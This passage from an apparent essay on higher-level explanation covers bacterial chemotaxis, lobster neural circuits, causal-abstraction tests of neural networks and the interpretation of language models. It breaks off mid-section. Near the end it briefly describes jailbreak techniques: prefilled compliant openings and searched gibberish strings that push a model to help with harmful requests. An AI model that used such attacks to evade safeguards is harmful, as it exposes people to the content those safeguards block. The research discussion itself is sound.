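| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.54 bits | 0.14 bits |
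| Scarlet or cyan, with no other colours shown | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Knowing the exact colour gives us as much information about pecking as knowing "red or not red", which fits Woodward's later view that neither is worse. But only a third of the information in the exact colour is relevant, which fits his earlier preference for "red". "Scarlet or not scarlet" does badly on either view. Calculation doesn't solve Franklin-Hall's problem. In the last row, "scarlet or cyan" does as well as "red or not red" because we left out every colour that would have lowered its score.

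### Changing the explanandum

Which level meets some of these criteria depends on what we want to explain. Suppose Sophie pecks at every shade of red but pecks hardest at scarlet. If we ask why she pecked hard rather than gently, "red" is no longer proportional to the effect, and the exact shade is no longer conditionally irrelevant. The higher-level explanation of why she pecked at all is still as good as before.

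We can also ask why pigeons in general peck. Blanchard points out that the long list of things that make pigeons peck answers this question well, and is a bad answer only when we want to know why Sophie pecked just now.

Once we have chosen a cause, an effect and the background conditions, what an intervention would do is a matter of fact. Blue targets don't make Sophie peck, whatever anyone wants to know about her. Whether a relation holds under a given change is also a matter of fact. The relation between red targets and pecking breaks down in the dark whichever question we ask. But if one relation holds despite darkness and another holds despite hunger, we can call one more stable overall only by deciding which change matters more.

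We can calculate effective information from a table of how the system moves between states, without specifying an explanandum. This makes it look more objective, but the description with the highest effective information can leave out what we need to know. In the altered four-state system, someone who wants to keep the system out of the fourth state has to avoid the third, but that description groups the third state with the two safe ones.

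## Experiments on cells and neural circuits that separate the levels

Biologists have tested real cells in a way similar to the philosopher's example of Sophie the pigeon. They change the amounts of a cell's components without changing how those components affect one another, and see which outputs change. If an output stays the same, the amounts are conditionally irrelevant to it, meaning that they make no further difference once the organisation is fixed. Experiments on a gut bacterium and on the nerve cells that drive a lobster's stomach show how far this irrelevance extends.

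### How a bacterium adapts

*Escherichia coli* swims in runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate is increasing, the cell tumbles less often and so swims longer in the same direction.

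If someone adds a lot of aspartate everywhere at once, the bacterium almost stops tumbling. Over the next few minutes its tumbling rate climbs back to the old value, although the aspartate is still there. This adaptation lets the bacterium detect changes against background concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000, according to the Biocircuits textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*.

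The response and the recovery depend on these steps:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface switch between an active and an inactive form. Active receptors cause a protein called CheY to pick up a phosphate group.
2. CheY with phosphate binds to the cell's motors and makes the cell tumble.
3. Attractant makes receptors more likely to be inactive, so tumbling quickly becomes rarer.
4. More slowly, an enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes methyl groups from active receptors.

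When attractant switches receptors off, CheB has fewer active receptors to demethylate, so methyl groups build up and activity rises again. This explains why the tumbling rate recovers, but not why it returns to the old value rather than stopping short or overshooting.

In earlier models, the cell returned exactly only if it had the right amount of each protein. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed that the return depends on how the proteins are connected. They simulated thousands of altered bacteria. When they randomly doubled or halved every quantity in the model, more than 80 per cent of these versions still came within about 15 per cent of a perfect return.

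### Changing the amounts

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this proposal in living cells. They gave bacteria that lacked the gene for CheR a controllable replacement, which let them vary the amount of CheR about a hundredfold. They then filmed the bacteria swimming with and without a large dose of aspartate.

They measured the precision of adaptation by dividing the tumbling rate of cells without aspartate by the rate that cells with aspartate settled at. A perfect return gives 1, and normal cells scored 0.98. These are some of the results for altered cells, as Biocircuits read them off the original graphs:

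| CheR compared with normal | Time to adapt | Settled tumbles per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 times | 22 minutes | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 times | 13 minutes | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 times | 9 minutes | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 times | 5 minutes | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5.7 times | 1 minute | 0.65 | 0.98 |

Across this range, the time to adapt fell more than twentyfold and the settled tumbling rate roughly tripled. Precision varied, but it didn't rise or fall steadily with the amount of CheR, and Alon and colleagues found no departure from 1 beyond experimental error. The measurements were scattered enough that the experiment could have missed a small effect, but not one comparable to the changes in adaptation time and tumbling rate.

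The researchers also varied other proteins. Extra CheB made cells tumble less and adapt more slowly. Cells without CheZ, a protein that removes phosphate from CheY, tumbled more. In every case the cells still returned to their own earlier tumbling rate.

### Why the return is exact

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained the result with an idea from engineering. A simplified version needs only one equation. Let $m$ be the average amount of methylation and $a$ the fraction of receptors that are active. Suppose CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate $R$, and CheB removes them at a rate $B$ times the activity:

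$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R - Ba.$$

Methylation stops changing only when activity $a = R/B$. Because $R/B$ doesn't depend on the concentration of attractant, activity has to settle at the same value whatever the concentration.

If $R = 1$ and $B = 4$, activity settles at 0.25. Suppose a dose of attractant cuts it to 0.05. Methylation then rises, at first at a rate of $1 - 4(0.05) = 0.8$, until activity is back at 0.25. If we double $R$ to 2, activity settles at 0.5 and returns to 0.5 after a dose of attractant. Activity returns to its earlier level because of the wiring, meaning which protein acts on what, but the level itself depends on the amounts of the proteins. Without CheR, $R = 0$ and activity settles at zero, which fits the observation that cells without CheR didn't tumble.

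We can also change the wiring and leave the amounts alone. Suppose CheB removed methyl groups from all receptors, active or not, so that

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R - Bm.$$

With the same $R$ and $B$, methylation would now settle at 0.25 regardless of the attractant level. If activity equals $m$ without attractant and half of $m$ with it, adding attractant would cut activity from 0.25 to 0.125, where it would stay. With the original wiring, methylation would rise to 0.5 and bring activity back to 0.25.

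Engineers call the original arrangement integral feedback, because methylation adds up, or integrates, the gap between the actual activity and $R/B$ over time. A car's cruise control can work the same way. On a hill, it keeps opening the throttle while the car is below the chosen speed, so it doesn't need to measure the slope. Yi and colleagues argue that any system that adapts perfectly despite changes in its components must have some form of integral feedback. If so, integral feedback provides the kind of explanation Kitcher wanted for Mendel's rule, because it identifies what physically different systems have in common.

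### Testing the wiring

Exact adaptation doesn't depend on protein amounts, but that alone doesn't show which connections it does depend on. Alon and colleagues ruled out one feedback loop that many researchers had thought responsible, in which active receptors cause CheB to pick up phosphate and work faster. They gave bacteria a version of CheB without the part that receives the phosphate, and the cells still adapted exactly.

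*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports another experiment, which changed the receptors themselves. Replacing any one of the sites where methyl groups attach to the aspartate receptor with the amino acid alanine made adaptation less precise. Precise adaptation can therefore withstand large changes in the amount of CheR, but not every change in what CheR and CheB act on.

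The distinction between wiring and amounts isn't completely sharp. The wiring rule that CheB acts only on active receptors is also a claim about an amount, because it means that CheB acts on inactive receptors at a rate of zero or close to it. *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis* (Mello and Tu, 2003) derives six conditions for a perfect return in a fuller model. For example, attractant must bind to receptors much faster than methylation changes, and certain reaction rates must stay in the same ratio at every level of methylation. Real cells may not meet all six conditions, but the model came close to a perfect return over a much wider range of values than the conditions allow.

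Mello and Tu also question whether CheR really adds methyl groups at a constant rate. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes CheR as preferring inactive receptors. If CheR acted only on those, the equation would be

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R(1-a) - Ba,$$

and activity would settle at $R/(R+B)$. With $R = 1$ and $B = 4$, that is 0.2, and doubling $R$ raises it to about 0.33. The attractant still doesn't appear, so the explanation survives this change to the chemistry.

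Averaging over many cells can also make adaptation look more exact than it is in individual cells. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* reports that, after a dose of attractant, signalling activity in single bacteria returned on average to only 79 per cent of its earlier level, with large differences between cells. The equation describes exact adaptation, which real bacteria approach to different degrees.

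### One cell, several explananda

The wiring explains why a bacterium's tumbling rate returned to its old value rather than staying low. We can leave out how much CheR the cell has, provided it has some and $R$ is less than $B$, since activity can't exceed 1. But we need the amount of CheR to explain why the rate settled at 0.65 tumbles per second rather than 0.19, or why recovery took one minute rather than 22. The higher-level description, which leaves out the amounts, is therefore enough to explain the return to the old rate, but not the rate itself or the recovery time.

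Kollmann, Løvdok and colleagues (2005) point out in *Design principles of a bacterial signalling network* that a cell's precise return to its earlier level of phosphorylated CheY helps it find food only if that level suits its motors. The level can differ from the ideal by only about a third. Beyond this, the cell tumbles nearly all the time or hardly ever, so it can't navigate properly even if it adapts perfectly.

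This seems to conflict with Alon and colleagues' report that bacteria with unusual tumbling rates but normal adaptation navigate about as well as normal ones. However, the motors respond steeply to CheY, so a small change in CheY can greatly change how often a cell tumbles. So cells with quite different tumbling rates may all be within the motors' working range.

Genetically identical bacteria contain different amounts of these proteins, so Kollmann and colleagues asked how the settled level stays within such narrow limits. The amounts tend to rise and fall together, partly because the cell makes many of the proteins from the same stretch of RNA. If $R$ and $B$ both double, $R/B$ doesn't change. But a larger number of active receptors also adds more phosphate to CheY, so the phosphate has to be removed faster. In *E. coli*, CheZ removes it, and the amount of CheZ rises along with the other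 proteins. When the researchers raised all the proteins together to up to 6.6 times their normal level, the bacteria navigated about as well as before.

Kollmann and colleagues then simulated four possible wirings, using the differences they had measured between cells. All four gave a precise return. The simplest, based on Barkai and Leibler's model, couldn't reproduce the experiment in which all the proteins increased, but *E. coli*'s actual wiring could. The actual wiring includes the loop that adds phosphate to CheB, and in the simulations this loop made the settled level vary less between cells. The loop therefore helps explain why most cells settle at a useful level, but not why the return is exact.

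Whether protein amounts matter to a given output can depend on the wiring. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* compares *E. coli* with *Bacillus subtilis*, which has two additional feedback loops. A model of *B. subtilis* predicts that its steady-state level of phosphorylated CheY and its adaptation time are both insensitive to the amounts of CheR and CheB. If this prediction is correct, the wiring explains more about *B. subtilis* than about *E. coli*.

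### Twenty million model circuits

A diagram of which protein acts on what explains much of how the bacterium adapts, but a similar diagram explains much less about the circuit that drives a lobster's stomach muscles.

A circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, produces a repeating firing pattern called the pyloric rhythm. A pacemaker group of neurons fires a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY. The connections between neurons, or synapses, are nearly all inhibitory. The pacemaker silences LP and PY, which fire as they recover, and the strength and speed of each synapse help determine which recovers first.

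Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, giving 150 combinations. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, ranging from no connection to strong enough to override almost every other influence on the receiving neuron. That gave 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths, and $150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$ circuits in all.

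About 4 million of these circuits, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, comparing 15 features, such as the length of each burst and of the whole cycle, with recordings from 99 lobsters. By this test, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, were normal.

The normal circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10 per cent on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the full range.

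Philosophers had argued for multiple realisation mainly from hypothetical cases, but in these simulations researchers could count the realisations. Simulations alone can't show that real lobsters differ as much as the models do. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny, Szücs and colleagues (2007) question whether searching a database of models is a suitable way to find out. However, Prinz and colleagues also cite measurements from real animals, in which the strength of a given electrical current in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals.

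The details still matter. Almost 98 per cent of the 20 million circuits failed the stricter test, even though all of them had the same basic wiring diagram, except those in which some synapses had zero strength. Some circuits with identical synapses produced quite different rhythms because their neurons differed. The successful circuits share a suitable balance among many quantities, and no single quantity is enough to tell whether a circuit has it. Here, unlike in the bacterium, the wiring diagram isn't a sufficient higher-level explanation.

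Which details matter also depends on what we want to explain. Every version of LP and PY appeared in circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms, but the versions of the pacemaker differed between these groups. To explain why one circuit runs faster than another, we should therefore look first at the pacemaker.

### The same rhythm with different breaking points

Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can behave differently when disturbed. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, cite experiments on crustaceans that all produced the usual pyloric rhythm at ordinary temperatures. Extreme temperatures made the rhythm "crash" in different ways in different animals.

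Onasch and Gjorgjieva studied the problem in an even simpler circuit of two neurons that inhibit each other and take turns firing. Such circuits help produce breathing and walking. The researchers built 7,690 model circuits with nearly the same alternating output, then strengthened or weakened the currents inside the neurons in small steps. A change that barely affected one circuit could badly disrupt another.

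They also found that some combinations of a few currents predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular disturbance, even when its other details were unknown. So a useful description can include more than the rhythm but less than every current, and disturbing the circuit is a way to find it.

Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, asked whether synaptic or intrinsic conductances matter more to the pyloric rhythm. A conductance measures how easily an electrical current flows, either at the connections between neurons (synaptic) or in the neurons themselves (intrinsic). They built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but very different conductances. They then changed either all 27 intrinsic conductances or all seven synaptic ones by random amounts, testing 1,000 variations for each size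 of change. At the largest size, a conductance could end up anywhere between zero and twice its original value.

In all 100 circuits, changing the intrinsic conductances disrupted the rhythm more easily than changing the synaptic ones. The circuits differed in how much change they could withstand. Two circuits can therefore fit the same higher-level description, "produces a normal pyloric rhythm", and differ in the stability of that rhythm. To explain why one animal's rhythm failed in warm water and another's didn't, we have to cite the conductances, or some combination of them, that made the difference, because both animals started with a normal rhythm.

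The finding about intrinsic conductances may not apply to other neural circuits. All the synapses in this model are inhibitory, and Fournier and colleagues say that synaptic changes might matter more in a circuit where most synapses are excitatory.

### Mapping the range

The higher-level description of these circuits is sufficient over a limited range of conditions. In normal conditions, anyone who knows that a lobster has the usual rhythm can predict the order in which its stomach muscles will contract, whatever its conductances are. Outside that range, the prediction also depends on the conductances.

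Researchers can use experiments or simulations to look for the limits of the range over which a circuit keeps its rhythm. Fournier and colleagues took two of their model circuits, varied two conductances at a time, and marked where the rhythm survived. For three pairs of synaptic conductances, one circuit kept its rhythm over 62, 87 and 94 per cent of the area tested, and the other over 88, 87 and 83 per cent. For pairs of intrinsic conductances, the figures were between 49 and 61 per cent. The regions had complicated shapes that differed between the circuits, so researchers can't reliably use a map of one circuit to predict where another will keep its rhythm.

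This method can't produce a complete map, because each circuit has 34 conductances and testing just ten values of each in every combination would take $10^{34}$ simulations. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to estimate which model settings would produce a given set of observations. They trained it on simulations run with many different settings, and used this approach to estimate which combinations of neurons and synapses could produce a recorded pyloric rhythm.

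A living circuit can also change its own conductances in response to a disturbance. When researchers cut off the ganglion's input from the rest of the nervous system, the rhythm stops, but it returns over several days. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, Stolting and Beer (2026) note that recovered circuits often have different conductances from before. This is evidence of multiple realisation within a single animal.

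The recovery is puzzling because each neuron seems to adjust itself according to its own average activity, which doesn't directly show the order in which the neurons fire. Every average could be right while the order was wrong. Stolting and Beer simulated many circuits with this kind of self-adjustment and found that some reliably restored the right order after a disturbance, while others couldn't, however well the researchers tuned the adjustment.

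Whether a circuit recovered reliably depended on which arrangements it could reach as it adjusted itself. In the circuits that did, every reachable arrangement with the target averages also had the right order, so restoring the averages restored the order. In the others, some reachable arrangements had the target averages but the wrong order, so a circuit could return every neuron to its usual average activity and still produce the wrong rhythm.

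## How to tell a real higher-level organisation from one read into the system

Biologists who study the lobster's stomach know which neurons fire in which order, but researchers who propose that an artificial neural network follows a certain algorithm first have to decide which of the network's internal states stand for the algorithm's variables. With enough freedom in making that match, they could find almost any algorithm in almost any system, and we would learn about the matching rather than the network. Proportionality doesn't help here, because we can use it only to choose between variables we already know are in the system.

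Philosophers first raised this problem for ordinary objects. Suppose a program makes a traffic light go from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock on a windowsill changes slightly all the time as it warms, cools and wears away. We could call its exact physical state at noon "red", its state a minute later "green", its state at two minutes past "amber", and its state at three minutes past "red" again. Under these labels, the rock has run the program. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) describes two general versions of this argument. Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every simple automaton that has no inputs or outputs. John Searle argued that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description.

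The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a system needs more than labelled states to run a program. It must have a separate part for each of the program's variables, and those parts must affect one another as the variables do, even in situations that never arise. To run the program, the rock would have to change to "green" next even if someone had put it into its "red" state an hour later, and we have no reason to think it would.

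### Swapping states between two inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this requirement precise by using causal abstraction. This is a tested match between a simple causal model and a detailed one, such that interventions on both have corresponding effects. For a neural network, the test has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm for the task and list its intermediate variables.
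2. Match each variable to part of the network's internal state.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. In the base run, replace the part matched to one variable with the same part from the source run, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps for which they agree.

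Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that either both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results.

Here is a small network for this task, adapted from one of their examples. Each input $x_1, \dots, x_4$ is 0 or 1, and four neurons compute

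$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(0, x_1 - x_2), & h_2 &= \max(0, x_2 - x_1),\\
h_3 &= \max(0, x_3 - x_4), & h_4 &= \max(0, x_4 - x_3).
\end{aligned}
$$

The sum $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network computes

$$y = \max\big(0,\ |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99(d_1 + d_2)\big),$$

and the answer is "yes" if $y = 0$. We match the algorithm's result for the first pair to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, and swap them:

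| Run | Inputs | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 and 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Source | 1, 0 and 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with $h_1, h_2$ from source | 1, 1 and 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm also gives "yes" after the swap, because it now has two pairs that don't match. Neither original run gave that answer, so the swap didn't just copy an answer from one run to the other. The network and the algorithm agree for all 256 combinations of base and source. If we had matched the variable to $h_1$ alone, they would have agreed for only 176, or 69 per cent. Swapping a neuron that had no effect would give 50 per cent agreement, because half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer.

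Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. Suppose one neuron holds $a + b$ and another holds $a - b$. Neither holds $a$, but half their sum equals $a$. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, $\phi$, which describes the network's state in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, reverse the map and let the network continue. They usually train the map so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output.

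Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the pairs task from examples. Researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate sets of neurons, but they could after rotating the coordinates, a simple linear map.

### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps more complicated than rotations, and such a map can compute part of the algorithm itself. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that calculates the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The circuit also stores whether the first pair matches but doesn't use this, and it has no variable for the second pair.

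However, we can use the other two facts to work out whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", the second pair doesn't match. An alignment map can make the same calculation and so supply the missing variable.

Suppose we repeat the swap from the table on this circuit. The map's coordinates then describe two pairs that don't match. To convert these coordinates back into a circuit state, the map must compute the corresponding answer, "yes", and put it where the circuit stores its answer. The circuit then outputs "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Every swap succeeds this way, even though the map, rather than the circuit, makes the final comparison.

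Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a match nearly always exists. With no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs form a list, which can be infinite, as with sentences;
- different inputs produce different internal states at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it;
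- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

Since every input produces a different state, the state determines which input the network received and therefore what value each variable should have. After a swap, the map can use this information to produce a state that leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic. They prove, for example, that a language model with the standard design and random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding.

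The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. The researchers therefore trained maps of different complexity, first on a network with three layers of 16 neurons that had learned the pairs task. With linear maps, the score for the natural algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which seemed to show where the algorithm's variables were. Non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect score at every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

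They also tested language models on sentences like Kelly's one about John and Mary, where the model must name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, ranging in size from 31 million to 410 million weights. The largest model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only when the model was fully trained.

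The researchers still failed to find some matches. For the pairs task, one algorithm's only intermediate variable was a copy of the first input, and its score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit over 99 per cent of 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55 per cent of 1.28 million. The map that the theorem describes was probably too complicated for their method to find.

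These results are a problem for higher-level explanations because a network with random weights can't do the task. If we say that a model wrote "Mary" because it kept track of the order of the names, we mean that it does something an untrained model doesn't, so a test that both models pass can't support the claim.

The theorem also undermines one defence of higher-level explanations, that networks with different weights share the same organisation. If any map is allowed, all networks that solve a task and meet the theorem's conditions share both that organisation and every rival to it.

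### Whether the maps overfit

The researchers scored the maps on examples held out from training, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the scores. A map that had only memorised its training examples should have failed on new ones.

In the language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but contained the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers trained and tested the maps on different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear map scored fairly well. So the earlier success with the untrained model seems to have depended on how it happened to encode particular names.

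The pairs task is harder to explain this way, because its inputs are random numbers and its test examples share no names or other items with the training examples. A likelier explanation is that a network with random weights still preserves information about its inputs, and a flexible map can learn to compare those inputs itself. The map would then work on new examples because comparing two things is a general procedure, which is also why it works on the one-step circuit. So success on new data shows that the map and the network together follow the algorithm, but not how much of the computation the network does.

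### Parasite features

The proof of the theorem fails if researchers can use only linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They then add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but does not connect to anything later in the network.

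Suppose this neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Elsewhere, the model has a verb signal that leads to "are" when positive and "is" when negative. Both subjects are singular, so let the signal be −0.5 for each. The two states are

$$\text{man} = (-1, -0.5), \qquad \text{woman} = (1, -0.5).$$

Now we choose a map with a coordinate at 45° to both axes. Along this diagonal, the man's and woman's states are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Giving the man's state the woman's value on the diagonal adds 1 to both of its numbers, giving $(0, 0.5)$. The verb signal is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The gender neuron affects nothing in the model, but this result makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

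A parasite feature joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. A linear map can provably make this connection if the inputs form two clusters that are tight and far enough apart. A similar proof covers rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights, they made the subject's gender change the verb from singular to plural. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions, and a rotation alone had a weaker effect.

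Nobody would propose that English works this way, so this false match is unlikely to fool anyone. The paper's other main example is more worrying because the variable is plausible. When Llama 3.1, another language model, adds two-digit numbers, it might keep track of whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If it does keep track, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. Earlier researchers couldn't produce this change with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map could.

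Further checks suggest that the model doesn't use this variable to add. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that led to singular and plural verbs. Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent on average.

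The map could also use the same carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which is inconsistent with carrying. Llama may still represent the carry in another form that these maps can't find.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

More than one explanation can fit a network perfectly, even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

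The network was small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits, meaning the parts that could connect the inputs to the output. The search found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their variables. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

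Larger networks had more explanations. When layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The problem doesn't seem to be limited to these tiny networks. In a larger network trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

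Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts, so they needn't count it as a failure to find several explanations. But Méloux and colleagues kept both the behaviour and the kind of explanation fixed, so we can't reconcile their results by saying that the explanations answer different questions.

Some of the explanations may be compatible. A network can store the same variable in two places, and a circuit that can do a task on its own may be only a backup in the complete network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is. If two algorithms predict different results for the same intervention on the network, they are harder to reconcile, but we can test them. If they predict the same result for every possible intervention, choosing between them is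 more like choosing between the allele and genotype descriptions of sickle-cell disease.

### Safeguards

Researchers can make false matches less likely by using simple maps. A rotation can't make the comparison that the one-step circuit leaves out or look up what each variable should be for every input. But limiting the map to rotations assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no exception in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables non-linearly. Where the assumption is wrong, researchers who use simple maps will miss real organisation. They can also still find parasite features with these maps.

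Another safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. Training can't explain this copy's score, so a high score suggests that the map itself is producing the result. The comparison assumes that trained and untrained networks are equally easy to map, but in the experiment with names, the two smallest language models scored lower after full training than before it. The test could also miss parasite features, because they can exploit something the trained model has learned, such as how to make a verb plural.

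Testing on new inputs rules out memorisation only if the inputs are new in the relevant respect. In the experiment with names, new names exposed the false match, but new sentences didn't. A stricter test is to use the map only to read the network's state, and then predict which unfamiliar inputs the network will get right. The map can't supply the right answers because it doesn't change that state.

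Geiger and colleagues report that variables found with linear maps have helped to predict how models handle variations on a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. They compare this to a child who has done the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the general algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. Such predictions assume that the network handles new inputs as it handles familiar ones, so if a prediction fails, the network may still use the algorithm, but for a narrower range of inputs.

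Researchers can also test the map by predicting the results of interventions that they didn't use to fit it. If they fitted it by swapping states, they can try removing those states or changing them slightly. In the one-step circuit, deleting the stored result for the first pair would leave every answer correct, although the algorithm needs that result. The carry variable in Llama failed a similar test. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a false match will pass such tests, because it covers only swaps between states that arise from real inputs and earlier swaps.

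This safeguard is reliable only if a network's response to an unusual change reflects how the network normally works. Language models sometimes compensate for a missing part, which would make a variable they use look unimportant. A large change can also put a network into a state that no input would produce, and make a part look important when it normally does nothing.

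## Which level predicts what language models do

When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its notes that the sum was correct. It then began its answer with "No" and called the sum incorrect, before calling it correct in the next line and apologising for the confusion. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss this reply in *The Persona Selection Model*. We can describe it at three levels.

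The output procedure explains why the wrong word stayed on the page. The program had already added "No" to the text, and a model that writes left to right can't erase. We need the computation inside the network to explain why "No" came first despite the notes. The third candidate is the persona, a character with fairly steady traits that a language model enacts in its text. Marks and colleagues guess that the network had learned two conflicting things about this character: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks.

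The output procedure and the network are parts of one system, while the persona is a more abstract description of what that system does, so the three aren't steps on a single scale. We can still compare them by what each lets people predict before they see the output and what each lets them change. A description that does well on both is less likely to be something an observer has read into the system.

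### What the output procedure predicts

The program feeds the network all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Someone who can write the first words of an answer can therefore influence the rest. If the answer to a harmful request already begins "Sure, I'm happy to help", the model will often go on to help. Marks and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this by searching for near-gibberish strings that make such an opening likely.

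Treating the model as something that continues documents also explains some replies that make no sense as conversation. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python program. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a conversation, it continued them as part of a computer file. Both replies are plausible continuations of a document containing those words, though no helpful character would answer that way.

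From the output procedure, we can predict that changing the text so far will change what follows, but not how. An answer that begins "Sure" usually goes on to comply because the network has learned that texts tend to be consistent. McCoy and colleagues also forecast errors from the training objective rather than the output procedure.

### Planning a rhyme

People sometimes take "it only predicts the next token" to mean that the network looks no further ahead than that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

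A network could write such a line by improvising, producing something sensible and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. It could also choose the last word first and write towards it. The researchers expected improvisation.

They built a second network that imitates Claude's internal activity using 30 million features, many of which people can label, and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Some of the important features were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

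Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers then intervened on Claude itself:

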